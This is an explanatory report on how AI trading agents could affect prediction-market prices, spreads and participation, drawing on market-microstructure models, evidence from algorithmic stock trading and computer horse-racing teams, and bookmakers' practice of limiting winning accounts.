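Joint profit = √N ÷ (N + 1) × σ(value) × σ(noise)

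The two σ terms are the standard deviations of the informed estimate around the opening price (10 cents in the table) and of the noise traders' net order (10,000 contracts).

| AI traders (N) | Variance left | Joint profit | Profit per trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $500 | $500 |
| 4 | 1/5 | $400 | $100 |
| 9 | 1/10 | $300 | $33 |

Because market makers break even, the noise traders' losses equal the AI traders' joint profit. Noise traders therefore lose less to nine competing AI traders than to one. The market is also deeper with nine, so moving the price by a cent takes an order two-thirds larger than with one. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, by contrast, the spread widens as the informed share grows. The two results are compatible because the first informed trader creates the adverse selection, while in Kyle's model further traders with the same information mostly compete away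 the first one's profit.

Competition reduces the profit available to pay for research. Suppose research costs each AI trader $60 per market. Five traders would each earn about $75 before that cost, but six would each earn only $58, so five will enter and a sixth of the variance will remain. If half of the recreational betting disappears, profits halve, only three traders can cover their costs, and a quarter of the variance remains.

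The results are different if each trader makes its own errors. If nine traders have estimates with independent errors as large as the original uncertainty, Dridi and Germain's formulas imply that a quarter of the variance remains instead of a tenth, but the traders jointly earn $354 instead of $300. Each one knows less, but none can predict exactly what the others will do, so they compete less aggressively. Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov (2017) showed that with a very large number of informed traders, prices can still combine all the available information if noise traders' demand is unrelated to the asset's value or tends to be higher when the asset is worth more.

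AI traders built on the same language model may be closer to the case where traders have identical information, except that Kyle's insider is right about the value and these traders could all be wrong. If nine AI traders share a mistaken estimate of 64 percent, competition will push the price toward 64 percent just as efficiently as it would toward a correct estimate.

The formulas also assume that the traders don't collude. In *Competition and Collusion Among Strategic Traders Who Face Uncertainty* (2025), Banerjee, Malikov and Prokopev find that colluding isn't always more profitable than competing when traders are unsure how much noise trading to expect.

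### Why cheaper research doesn't remove the need for losers

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) shows that prices can't be fully accurate when information is costly. If a price already reflected everything that research could discover, nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did research, the price would reflect none of it, and someone could profit by doing some. Prices therefore have to stay wrong by enough for the traders who correct them to cover the cost of their research.

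Grossman and Stiglitz's traders choose between paying for research and learning what they can from the price. People keep switching until both choices are equally attractive, and in that equilibrium the share of the researchers' information missing from the price is:

Missing share = (e^(2rc) − 1) ÷ n

Here c is the cost of research, r measures how strongly traders dislike risk, and n is the variance that research can predict divided by the variance it can't. If research can predict half of the total variance, n is 1. In that case, when 2rc is 0.1, the price leaves out 10.5 percent of the information. Halving the cost of research reduces that to 5.1 percent.

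AI is likely to cut this cost substantially. In the Kyle example, lowering the cost per market from $60 to $5 lets 33 traders enter instead of five, and the remaining variance falls from a sixth to a thirty-fourth. Total spending on research falls from $300 to $165. A human professional whose research still costs $60 could expect to earn back only about $5, even if her estimates were as good as the machines'.

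The amount of noise trading doesn't appear in Grossman and Stiglitz's formula. If noise traders such as recreational bettors leave, just enough people stop doing research to keep the price as informative as before. This result assumes that each trader is too small to move the price and that only dislike of risk limits how much they buy. That fits prediction markets badly, since a trader's own orders often move the price on Kalshi. Kyle's model is probably a better guide for small markets, and in it prices do become less accurate when recreational bettors leave.

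In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, trading volume falls toward zero as noise disappears. It also falls toward zero when research becomes cheap enough that everyone does it, because traders who all know the same things have little to bet about. A market with any fixed running cost may therefore close while its price is still very informative.

Free research would therefore remove one expense without creating anyone to bet against. If everyone can get the same excellent forecast for free, nobody who wants to make money will take the losing side. Other costs, such as trading fees, would remain. At a price of 50 cents, Kalshi's fee of about 1.75 cents would stop an AI with a one-cent edge from trading. Some information, like the fraternity brothers' knowledge of the Bezos family's plans, would also still be missing from public documents.

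According to *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006), financial economists originally introduced noise traders as a theoretical device for solving problems of this kind. Betting markets are unusual in having plenty of real ones. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) argues that noise traders aren't strictly necessary. Grossman and Stiglitz assume that a trader's tolerance for risk doesn't depend on her wealth. If it does, the price combines people's information imperfectly even without noise, so research can still be profitable. This resolves the logical paradox, but it doesn't give an AI trader a supply of people willing to lose to it year after year.

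Grossman and Stiglitz also saw a danger in opening more markets. They considered adding a second security that pays 1 if an asset's return is above average and nothing otherwise, essentially a prediction market contract. Under weak assumptions, the two prices together would reveal everything the informed traders knew, so those traders could not recover the cost of their research. An exchange that lists a dozen contracts on the same inflation figure gives AI traders many prices to compare and may reduce the reward for researching the figure itself.

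### Whether AI agents would trade with one another

Suppose recreational bettors have gone and only AI agents remain. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that fully rational traders in this position wouldn't trade at all if everyone has already done all the hedging they want, traders agree about how to interpret new evidence, and it is common knowledge that both sides find any trade acceptable. Private information can't give them a reason to trade, because each trader will ask why the other side wants the bet. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

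Milgrom and Stokey give an example with five possible clues about an event. Trader A is considering betting trader B $1 on Yes at even odds. Neither trader can always see the exact clue.

| Clue | Probability of this clue | Chance of Yes | What A learns | What B learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
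| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the clue is 3. A knows it is 3 or 4 and calculates a two-thirds chance of Yes. B knows it is 2 or 3 and calculates a two-thirds chance of No. If they reason no further, both will be willing to bet.

A more careful trader works out when the other would refuse. B refuses on clue 1, because Yes is then very likely. So if A has learned "1 or 2" and B accepts, the clue must be 2, which is bad for A, so A should refuse. A also refuses on clue 5. So if B has learned "4 or 5" and A accepts, the clue must be 4, which is bad for B, so B refuses too. If A has learned "3 or 4" and B accepts, the clue must be 3, because B would refuse on 4. The bet then has an expected value of exactly zero, so any fee or dislike of risk would make A decline.

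Milgrom and Stokey also show that prices can change to reveal everyone's information even though nobody trades. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that this assumes traders can already calculate the right price, and so doesn't explain how their information gets into the price. An exchange provides part of an explanation, because an agent that learns bad news can cancel its offer to buy at 60 cents and post one at 40, and everyone can see the change. But the agent still needs some reason to post offers.

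Current AI agents fall short of Milgrom and Stokey's ideal. The six models that lost money on Kalshi in early 2026 kept trading as their losses grew, although a fully rational trader would have started to wonder what the other side knew. *Will AI Trade?* (2025) argues that limits on computation could keep agents trading where perfect reasoners would stop. Its evidence is indirect, because it treats agents' failure to settle on stable strategies as a form of trade. Owners are unlikely to keep funding agents that lose money, so such trading may not last.

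Agents that reason alike will also have fewer disagreements to bet on. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, had language models trade a risky asset in an experiment where human traders usually produce bubbles. The models mostly kept the price near the asset's known value, and their strategies varied less than people's do. Pricing is harder in a prediction market, where nobody knows the value in advance, but the less varied strategies suggest there would be less trade.

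Hedging is one of three motives that could keep a market of AI agents going. An importer who would lose money from a new tariff might have its agent bet that the tariff will pass, accepting a small expected loss as the price of insurance. Hedgers would bring in money, but prices probably still wouldn't be perfect. *Information and Competition with Speculation and Hedging* (Lee and Kyle, 2017) found that when everyone both hedges and speculates, strategic behavior keeps prices from being fully informative even with infinitely many traders.

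Another motive for trading is a difference in priors, the beliefs traders hold before seeing the evidence. AI agents may inherit these from their owners, as the agents on the investing app Public do when they follow a customer's strategy. Different priors may produce less trading than expected. If two agents start with different beliefs but agree about what each piece of news means, they will bet against each other when the market opens and then have no reason to adjust their bets as news arrives. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) shows that if what traders can verify meets a certain condition, they won't trade at all, whatever their priors. The remaining motive is a subsidy, which gives even identical agents money to compete for.

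### Predictions that an operator can check

The models' predictions depend on whether one or two AI traders dominate the market or many compete using much the same information.

| Measure | One or two AI traders | Many similar AI traders |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Wider, especially soon after news | Narrower again, unless recreational bettors have left |
| Accuracy at the close | Better | Better, and most of the gain comes earlier |
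| Human traders | Professionals lose profits; most recreational bettors stay | Few professionals remain; recreational bettors lose less per bet |
| Spending on research | High enough to attract rivals | Lower in total, spread over more traders |

Spreads are the easiest of these to measure, but an operator should compare contracts at the same price and with the same amount of time left before the close. Spreads ordinarily narrow as the outcome becomes clear, and the operator could otherwise mistake that for an effect of competition.

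Prices may be equally accurate at the close whether one AI trades or several compete. In Kyle's model with many rounds of trading, a lone insider buys gradually, but all of the insider's information reaches the price by the end. Competition brings the information out sooner, so the difference in accuracy should be largest well before the close. If the price fully matched the AI's estimates in the 64 and 36 percent example, its Brier score would improve by 0.14², or about 0.020. By Kyle's formula for a single round of trading, the improvement would be roughly 0.010 with one such AI and 0.018 with nine. An operator could look for this difference a week before the outcome.

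A market operator tracking the number of human traders needs to count professionals and recreational bettors separately. Professionals will probably leave first, because they bear the cost of research. If recreational bettors leave in large numbers as spreads widen, the market may be close to shutting down, and the operator shouldn't wait for the average spread to confirm it.

An exchange can't see most of what traders spend on research, but it can ask its largest traders, or count the accounts that trade profitably on information that isn't already in the price. It can also test the point on which Kyle disagrees with Grossman and Stiglitz by comparing the accuracy of prices before and after recreational betting falls for an unrelated reason, such as the end of a promotion. If accuracy falls too, the recreational bettors' losses were paying for the research.

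## Checking the predictions against stock markets and racing pools

Computer programs have traded American stocks on a large scale since the early 2000s, and teams have used computers to bet on horse races for decades. Although few of these programs resemble a language model that reads the news and estimates the chance of a new tariff, ordinary traders and bettors had to compete with machines that beat them. Economists can therefore check how spreads, accuracy and participation changed.

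### When programs began quoting stock prices

Spreads on large companies' shares narrowed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2003, although in theory they should widen when better-informed traders arrive. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) used a change in how the exchange published its prices. Clerks had been typing in the best offers to buy and sell by hand. Between January and May 2003, the exchange automated the job, starting with six stocks, then adding over 200 more, then all the rest. Trading programs need up-to-date prices, and electronic orders and cancellations rose by about 50 percent in the most active stocks.

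Because stocks switched on different dates, the economists could compare those that had switched with those that had not. They used 1,082 stocks over eight months. For the largest fifth of companies, half the quoted spread, which averaged 5.31 basis points (hundredths of a percent of the share price) over five years, fell by 0.50 basis points. They found no reliable effect for the smallest companies.

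The savings came from smaller losses to informed traders. Programs could withdraw an outdated offer before anyone took it, and prices moved more often without a trade. The traders who posted offers earned more per trade than before. Hendershott and his coauthors suggest this was because few firms had good programs yet, so competition was weak.

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the well-informed traders are customers who accept the market maker's offers. In New York, many of the programs posted the offers, so their information protected them from adverse selection. To predict the spread, an operator therefore needs to know whether its AI traders mostly post offers or accept them.

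Programs that accept offers do impose losses on other people. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2013), in *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, used data on 120 Nasdaq stocks from 2008 and 2009 to study 26 high-frequency trading firms, which trade very often and hold their positions briefly. The firms accounted for about 42 percent of trading in large companies and 18 percent in small ones. When they accepted offers, they tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors, which made prices more accurate. They made enough on these trades to cover the spread and fees, at the expense of the people whose offers they took.

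However, the direction of these trades predicted price changes only three to four seconds ahead, and it was correlated with public information such as economic announcements and movements in the wider market. The study can't show how accurate prices would have been without high-frequency traders, because those traders were active throughout the period. But a price that is right four seconds sooner doesn't help someone who checks the chance of a rate cut once a day.

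According to later research presented at Imperial College London, high-frequency traders account for 60 to 80 percent of price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect new information, mostly through the offers they post. An exchange could therefore miss its sharpest traders if it looks only at those who accept offers.

### Why faster prices can contain less information

*Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (Weller, 2018) examined how much prices reveal before companies announce their earnings. If a share price rises by 10 percent between a month before an announcement and a few days after it, and 6 points of that rise come at the announcement, investors had worked out less than half of the news in advance. Across 54,879 stock-quarters, each covering one company in one quarter, prices contained 9 to 13 percent less information when algorithmic trading was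 one standard deviation higher. The effect appeared up to a month before the announcement.

Prices can absorb known facts faster yet reflect fewer new discoveries, because fast reactions reduce the reward for making them. Suppose the trader in the Kyle example is a human researcher instead of an AI, and she thinks a contract priced at 50 cents is worth 64. If nobody notices the pattern in her orders, she buys 7,000 contracts at 57 cents and makes $490. If programs spot the pattern after she has bought 1,000 contracts at 51 cents and immediately push the price to 63, she makes only $130.

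The price is now closer to her estimate than the 57 cents it would otherwise have reached. But if her research cost $300, she has lost $170 and won't research the next contract, so its price stays at 50 cents until the official announcement. This could also happen to an AI trader that does expensive research, if cheaper programs can profit by watching its orders.

An experiment supports this explanation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission increased the tick size, the smallest step by which a price can change, for randomly chosen stocks. Lee and Watts (2018), in *Tick Size Tolls*, found that algorithmic trading in those stocks fell on all four of their measures. Prices before earnings announcements then predicted the earnings better, and more people looked up the companies' filings in the commission's online database. A larger tick also changes trading costs for everyone, so the experiment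 doesn't completely isolate the effect of algorithms. Still, if algorithms had been discouraging research, one would expect research to increase when algorithmic trading fell.

A prediction market can run a similar check by scoring both its closing prices and its prices from a day or a week before each inflation release. If the closing prices become more accurate while the earlier ones get worse, fast traders may be driving out the people who do research.

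### Generative AI in investment funds

Language models can do some of this research. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, estimated what share of hedge funds use them. They had ChatGPT assess companies from transcripts of their earnings calls, then checked whether its answers helped explain each fund's trades after accounting for ordinary financial data. By this measure, 21 percent of hedge funds used generative AI in 2022 and nearly 60 percent did in 2024. A survey of 33 of the funds gave similar figures.

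Hedge funds that relied heavily on AI earned 2 to 4 percentage points more a year, after adjusting for risk, than those that relied on it little. Other kinds of investment company did not gain significantly. The benefits went mainly to large, established hedge funds. Funds that had already hired AI specialists also gained much more than others, so access to the same model evidently didn't make everyone an equally good trader.

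Spreads changed much as Roşu's model predicts. In 2022, when about a fifth of hedge funds used generative AI, spreads were wider on the stocks those funds traded heavily. The effect was seven times as large on days when companies announced earnings. By 2024, when most funds had the tools, spreads on earnings days were no wider for these stocks than for others. Their prices also reacted more strongly in the first two days of earnings news and drifted less over the next 60, which suggests prices absorbed the news sooner.

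Reacting quickly to an announcement is different from anticipating it, and AI may improve some forecasts at the expense of others. In *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, Huang and You (2026) studied American mutual funds from 2010 to 2023, mostly before generative AI. They counted a fund as AI-driven from the quarter it first hired a manager with AI expertise, and compared it with a similar fund that had not hired one. After the hire, the fund's trades predicted earnings over the next year better and earnings in the third year ahead worse, by about the same amount.

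Share prices changed in the same way. When an existing shareholder adopted AI, the company's share price became more informative about the next year's earnings and less informative about earnings in the third year. Because the shareholder already owned the stock, Huang and You could rule out that AI funds had just bought different companies. The companies' own investment also became less responsive to their share prices, as one would expect if managers were learning less from them.

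Huang and You offer two reasons for the shift. AI has more data to learn from when it forecasts the near future, and a bet on next quarter's earnings pays off sooner and with less risk. Both reasons probably apply to prediction markets. A contract on an election two years away ties up money for two years, so AI traders may concentrate on contracts that settle next week. An operator should therefore check accuracy separately for short-term and long-term markets.

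Competition also seems to reduce AI traders' profits, as Kyle's model predicts. In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) found that AI hedge funds outperformed others in the early years but that their lead later shrank, even for early adopters. The advantage that Sheng and colleagues found may also shrink as the remaining funds catch up. In the laboratory markets of *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, an agent's earnings rose with its own capability but fell with the capability of the group as a whole.

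### How computer teams bet on horses

William Benter, who ran a computer betting team in Hong Kong, published his method in *Computer-Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (1994). A statistical model first estimates each horse's chance of winning from facts such as its past results. When the model rated a horse more highly than the public did, the horse's true chance tended to lie somewhere in between, because the public knew things that were missing from the data. Benter therefore combined the two estimates:

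Combined chance ∝ (model's chance)^α × (public's chance)^β

The results are then rescaled so that the horses' chances add up to 100 percent. The weights α and β come from past races. In this made-up race, both are 0.5.

| Horse | Model | Public odds | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 45.0% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 34.9% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 20.1% |

If the track takes 16 percent, horse A pays $0.84 ÷ 0.40, or $2.10 for each dollar staked. A team that trusted its model alone would expect to get back $1.05 and would bet. With the combined estimate, it would expect only 94.5 cents, so the bet is a mistake. Benter's method is also useful to an AI trader, because a market price usually contains information the trader has missed.

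Rebates can make such a bet profitable. The racing industry returns part of the cut to computer teams to attract them. A rebate of 8 cents per dollar staked raises the expected return on horse A to $1.025 per dollar. A team can therefore make money without overcoming the full cut that everyone else pays.

Pat Cummings of the National Racing Alliance says that as many as two dozen computer teams bet on American racing and that they probably account for 25 to 35 percent of all the money bet (Daily Racing Form, 2026). Their programs compare the live pools with their own estimates and can place thousands of bets in the last update before the race (Daily Racing Form, 2025).

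Waiting makes sense because everyone who backs a horse gets the same final odds. An early bet gets no better price, and it shows other bettors what the team thinks. On Kalshi or Polymarket, a trader who waits may find that someone else has already bought the cheap contracts.

### What late money does to the odds

Computer teams have probably made the final odds more accurate. Whelan (2026), in *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets*, describes many studies in which bettors lost more money on longshots than on favorites. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) models what happens when bettors with rebates can exploit this bias. In the model, they bet late, mostly on favorites, until no profitable bets remain, which shortens the odds on favorites and lengthens those on longshots. The bias shrinks but doesn't disappear, because these bettors still pay part of the track's cut.

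The example with horse A shows how much error can remain. A team with an 8-cent rebate needs to get back at least 92 cents per dollar, so it bets at $2.10 only if it thinks the horse has more than a 43.8 percent chance. If the true chance is 43 percent, nobody corrects the odds, even though the horse has only 40 percent of the pool. Without a rebate, the threshold would be 47.6 percent. The rebate therefore makes the odds more accurate, and the track funds it with money taken from all its bettors.

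The odds shown before the late money arrives are less useful. Past the Wire's *CAW Handle Fell. Retail Handle Rose. Saratoga Set a Record* (2026) gives the example of a bettor who backs a horse at 5–2, which would pay $3.50 per dollar, and sees it win at 8–5, which pays $2.60. With a 16 percent cut taken from the pool, the horse's share of the betting rose from 24 to 32 percent after the bet, so a forecast based on the earlier odds would have been 8 points below one based on the final odds.

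Early information matters to ordinary bettors because many of them bet before the teams do. American tracks publish their own forecast for each race, called the morning line. *Parallax and Tax* (2019) found that bettors overbet longshots more at some tracks than at others, and that the accuracy of a track's morning line predicts how much they do so.

The teams' success also costs other bettors money. Suppose the teams supply 23 percent of the stakes, as at Keeneland, and lose only 5.5 cents per dollar before rebates, as on horse A. With a 16 percent cut, everyone else must then lose an average of 19.1 cents per dollar. However, bettors who back different horses from the teams get a better payout if they win.

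These losses may also have driven people away, but the evidence for that is less clear. Betting on American races fell from $11.545 billion in 2021 to $11.037 billion in 2025, according to TrueNicks' *Dollars and Sense* (2026), and was running 4.52 percent lower in 2026. But betting had jumped during the pandemic, and the 2025 total matched that of 2019. After inflation, betting has fallen since 2019, though many things besides computer teams could have caused the decline.

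### New York's limits on computer betting

The New York Racing Association, which runs the Saratoga and Belmont racetracks, has gone furthest in restricting computer teams. In 2021 it barred them from the win pool during the last two minutes before a race. That ended the dramatic late changes in win odds, according to Thoroughbred Daily News' *CAW Play Plummets at Belmont Festival, But Total Handle Still Rises* (2026). But the economists Marshall Gramm and Nick McKinney found that from 2022 the teams' share of last-minute money grew significantly in several other pools, including the exacta, in which bettors pick the first two horses in order (Thoroughbred Daily News, *Gramm-McKinney Study Shows Late CAW Activity in NY Pools is Growing*).

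NYRA extended its restrictions to the remaining pools in February 2026. It defines computer betting as more than six bets per second. *NYRA to implement new guardrails for CAW activity* (McKenna, 2026) announced that such betting must stop one minute before the race, although later press reports give the cutoff as two minutes. After the cutoff, teams can still place up to six bets per second, or 360 in the last minute.

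NYRA's index of how sharply exacta payouts change fell from an average of 5.95 in January to 2.59 after the rule took effect, according to Daily Racing Form's *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026). The teams' share of the money fell from 20–22 percent to 12–13 percent, mostly because two of the roughly 20 teams left. The remaining teams now place most of their bets just before the cutoff.

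Steadier odds are not necessarily more accurate. Odds can become steadier because the teams bet earlier, which gives other bettors time to use their information, or because the teams leave, which means the odds contain less information. Both happened in New York. NYRA would need to compare the final odds with how often horses won, before and after the rule, to find out which mattered more.

The effect on ordinary bettors is also uncertain. Total betting fell by 23.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026, but the teams accounted for only five percentage points of the drop, and bad weather had forced NYRA to cancel nine days of racing. At the five-day Belmont festival, the teams bet 44.7 percent less than in 2025, yet total betting rose. Betting on Saratoga's summer season then rose 3.5 percent to a record $905.4 million.

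Halfway through the Saratoga season, NYRA reported that ordinary customers had bet $26.1 million more than a year earlier, while computer teams had bet $27.9 million less. Past the Wire asks whether NYRA counts a team's bets as ordinary ones when the team slows to six bets per second. If it does, relabeling could explain almost all of the increase. Relabeling couldn't explain why total betting rose at Belmont, but better races or weather could. The results are still some evidence against the fear that restricting computer teams would make total betting collapse.

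### Which predictions held

| Prediction | Stock markets | Racing pools |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads widen, then narrow | Yes with generative AI; in 2003 they narrowed from the start | Pools have no spread |
| Final prices become more accurate | Stocks have no final price | Probably, because the longshot bias shrank |
| Information reaches prices sooner | Yes for public news, but less research before announcements | No, much of it arrives just before the race |
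| Competition reduces profits | Yes for AI hedge funds | Unclear |
| Recreational bettors leave | Not tested | Unclear |

Stock markets are a poor guide to whether recreational bettors will stay. People buy shares to save for retirement and sell them when they need the money, and companies use financial markets to hedge. A saver who loses a few hundredths of a percent to a faster trader can still expect to profit from owning the stock. A bettor has no such expected return and pays far more to trade. In the Kalshi inflation market described earlier, buying at 32 cents when the midpoint was 30 cost nearly 7 percent, before fees. The cost for large stocks in Hendershott and colleagues' data was about 0.04 percent.

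Racing pools are more like prediction markets in this respect, since most people bet for enjoyment and lose on average. But the late rush of money depends on a rule that prediction markets don't have. Someone who buys a contract at 40 cents keeps that price even if an AI trader pushes it to 60 a minute later. The AI therefore has a reason to buy as soon as it can, and whoever was still offering to sell at 40 loses.

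## Deciding whether to limit accounts that win

A bookmaker pays sharps who win, but unlike a trader with a standing offer on an exchange, it knows who is betting and can refuse or reduce the next bet. It usually limits a customer by applying a stake factor, which is a multiplier on the normal maximum bet. If the normal maximum is $1,000, a customer with a stake factor of 0.02 can bet at most $20. A Massachusetts official used the same two amounts to explain limits to the state's gaming commissioners, according to Vixio's *Massachusetts Regulators Question Wager Limits Imposed By Sportsbooks*.

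A superhuman AI trader is an obvious candidate for an account limit. But a bookmaker that turns the AI away can't use the AI's bets to correct its odds.

### How a bookmaker spots a sharp

Waiting for a customer's results would be slow and expensive. Suppose a bettor makes an average profit of 3 percent on even-money bets, which means winning 51.5 percent of them. Each bet either doubles the stake or loses it, so the standard error of the average profit after n bets is about 1/√n. In a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, the average has to be 1.645 standard errors above zero:

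1.645 ÷ √n = 0.03, so n ≈ 3,000

Even after 3,000 bets, about half of such bettors would still have results that luck could explain. At $1,000 a bet, they would by then have cost the bookmaker an average of $90,000 each.

Closing line value shows much sooner because it compares the odds a bettor took with the closing odds and ignores the result. A bettor who took odds of 2.2 on a team that closed at 2.0 beat the closing odds by 10 percent, but part of that 10 percent only covers the bookmaker's margin. Closing odds of 2.0 imply a probability of 50 percent. If the implied probabilities of all outcomes add up to 105 percent, the team's chance is about 50 ÷ 105, or 47.6 percent, and the bettor's expected profit is (2.2 × 0.476) − 1, or 4.8 percent.

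Now suppose a bettor beats the closing odds by 3 percent on average, after allowing for the margin, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points per bet. The bookmaker then needs about (1.645 × 0.10 ÷ 0.03)² = 30 bets to notice, instead of 3,000.

This shortcut works only if the closing odds are accurate, which usually requires other well-informed people to have bet before the close. If an AI is the only bettor that understands a small market, it could win for months while the odds hardly move, so its closing line value would be close to zero.

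Bookmakers also look at when and where a customer bets. At a 2024 hearing described in CBS Sports' *Massachusetts regulators probe sportsbooks limiting expert bettors*, bookmakers complained about courtsiding, in which someone at a game bets a second or two before the odds reflect what just happened. Bookmakers watch for customers who jump from $25 bets to $5,000 and for groups who back the same outcome at the same moment.

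Bets on obscure markets attract bookmakers' attention because bookmakers can't research every market carefully. FanDuel told the hearing that it might offer 2,700 events and 37,000 different bets at once. BetMGM has warned customers that betting on "low-volume or unusual markets" could lead to limits, according to Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits*. An AI that researched every market carefully would find the most mistakes in the obscure ones.

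When a customer shows enough of these signs, the bookmaker lowers their stake factor, either for all markets or for particular ones. Some of these decisions may already involve AI. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission asked operators about this in 2025, and *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a wider review of how sportsbooks use AI.

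### How many accounts bookmakers limit

The best evidence that closing line value matters comes from data the Massachusetts Gaming Commission collected from its licensed operators. According to a staff memo in the commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025), customers who consistently beat the closing odds were more likely to have reduced limits, while those who didn't were more likely to have raised limits. Customers with raised limits were also far more likely to be VIPs, to whom a bookmaker may assign a personal host and offer perks.

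As of December 10, 2024, operators had limited 0.64 percent of Massachusetts accounts. Most of these limits were severe. Of the limited accounts, 12.7 percent could bet less than 1 percent of the normal maximum, and another 57.6 percent could bet between 1 and 24 percent of it. When the commission asked about the same accounts six months later, most stake factors were unchanged, even where the customer's closing line value had changed substantially. A customer mistaken for a sharp may therefore stay limited for a long time.

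British bookmakers appear to restrict far more accounts. *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* (Rhodes, 2025) reports that some of the largest online firms had restricted 643,779 of 14,923,840 active accounts, or 4.31 percent. The Gambling Commission, the regulator Rhodes headed, gathered these figures from the firms, but the two regulators counted different things.

| | Massachusetts | Britain |
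|---|---|---|
| Restrictions counted | Reduced stake factors | Reduced stake factors, closures and other commercial restrictions |
| Period | One day in December 2024 | The whole of 2024 |
| Compared with | Probably all registered accounts | Active accounts |
| Accounts restricted | 0.64% | 4.31% |
| Accounts with reduced stake factors | 0.64% | 2.68% |

The Massachusetts commission asked operators for their number of registered customers, which would include people who signed up for a promotion and never returned, and so would lower the share who were limited. Britain's regulator counted only active accounts, though Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* points out that the regulator didn't say exactly what "active" meant. The 2.68 percent of British accounts with reduced stake factors is the better comparison for the 0.64 percent in Massachusetts, but some of the remaining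 gap may come from how customers were counted.

Neither figure is a share of people, because one person can have accounts with many bookmakers. In Racing Post's own survey, 31.8 percent of respondents had faced a restriction on at least one account in the past year. People who answer a racing newspaper's survey are probably keener than most bettors, so that figure is likely too high for bettors in general.

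The British data also show how little bookmakers rely on results. Of the restricted accounts, 51.29 percent had lost money over their lifetime and 46.78 percent were in profit, compared with 25.42 percent of all active accounts in profit. By these figures, bookmakers had restricted about 8 percent of the accounts in profit and 3 percent of those that had lost money. Most winners were probably just lucky or bet too little for the bookmaker to care.

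### Beating bookmakers with their own odds

Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner experienced account limits as customers. In *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017), they tried to make money betting on soccer without a forecasting model. They averaged the odds of up to 32 bookmakers on 479,440 games. After they subtracted a constant for the bookmakers' margin, the probabilities implied by these averages matched the frequency of each result almost perfectly.

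Sometimes one bookmaker offered much better odds than the rest, perhaps to attract customers or to reduce its exposure to the other team. The researchers bet whenever:

Best odds > 1 ÷ (1/average odds − 0.05)

If the average odds on a home win were 2.0, they would bet at any odds above 2.22 (1 ÷ 0.45). They estimated from their data that the true chance of such a win was about 46.6 percent, so a bet at 2.22 had an expected profit of about 3.5 percent.

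| Test | Bets | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation at closing odds, 2005–2015 | 56,435 | 3.5% |
| Simulation at odds one to five hours before the game, 2015–2016 | 6,994 | 9.9% |
| Pretend bets at odds checked on bookmakers' sites, 2016 | 407 | 5.5% |
| Real bets, 2016 | 265 | 8.5% |

The real bets were normally $50 and made a total profit of $957.50 in five months. The reported return was 8.5 percent, but it would have been 7.2 percent if every stake had been $50, so some stakes may have been smaller. The pretend and real bets together did better than random betting with a p-value of 0.089, so the results alone couldn't establish that the strategy worked.

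Within months, several bookmakers had started to refuse the researchers' bets, inspect them by hand or reduce their size. Betway offered to take $10.45 and Sportingbet $1.25, and the researchers stopped betting.

Their bets gave bookmakers no new information about soccer. Each one showed only that a bookmaker's odds were out of line with its competitors', which it could have learned from their websites. Limiting such an account doesn't make a bookmaker's odds less accurate. An AI that has read the local injury reports also beats the closing odds, but its bets may give the bookmaker new information. A bookmaker that looks only at closing line value will treat the two accounts alike.

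The experiment also understates what software could do today. The researchers placed only about a tenth as many real bets as a simulation did over a similar period, because they had nobody to place them around the clock, whereas an AI agent could watch the odds all night.

### The arguments for and against limits

Operators say that limits protect them from unsustainable losses, courtsiding and betting syndicates, and that without limits they would have to offer everyone else worse odds. Glosten and Milgrom's model supports the point about odds, because a market maker with fewer informed customers can charge a smaller spread. However, a bookmaker could keep the savings. The betting site Complete Sports puts margins at 5 to 10 percent or more for most recreational bookmakers, which limit winners, and says that Pinnacle, which welcomes winners, charges much less. The two kinds of bookmaker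 attract different customers, so this isn't a clean test, but it gives no sign that limits lead to cheap betting.

Executives at the hearing also said they didn't limit people for winning. Kenneth Fuchs of Caesars said his firm banned customers for other reasons, such as suspicious betting patterns. The commission's data are hard to reconcile with that claim for the industry as a whole, although courtsiders would also beat the closing odds.

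Many critics don't ask bookmakers to accept every bet. Edelstein's *The Better You Bet, The Sooner You’re Gone* (2025) proposes that bookmakers publish their limiting policies and guarantee a minimum bet, as Australian rules already require. Critics also object that bookmakers treat losers better than winners. CBS News' *Online betting companies lavish losers with rewards while capping winners* (2026) describes extravagant perks for customers who lose large sums. Some bettors whose accounts are limited go to illegal sites. The journalist David Hill told the Massachusetts hearing that operators of offshore sites had noticed American customers returning because legal bookmakers had limited them.

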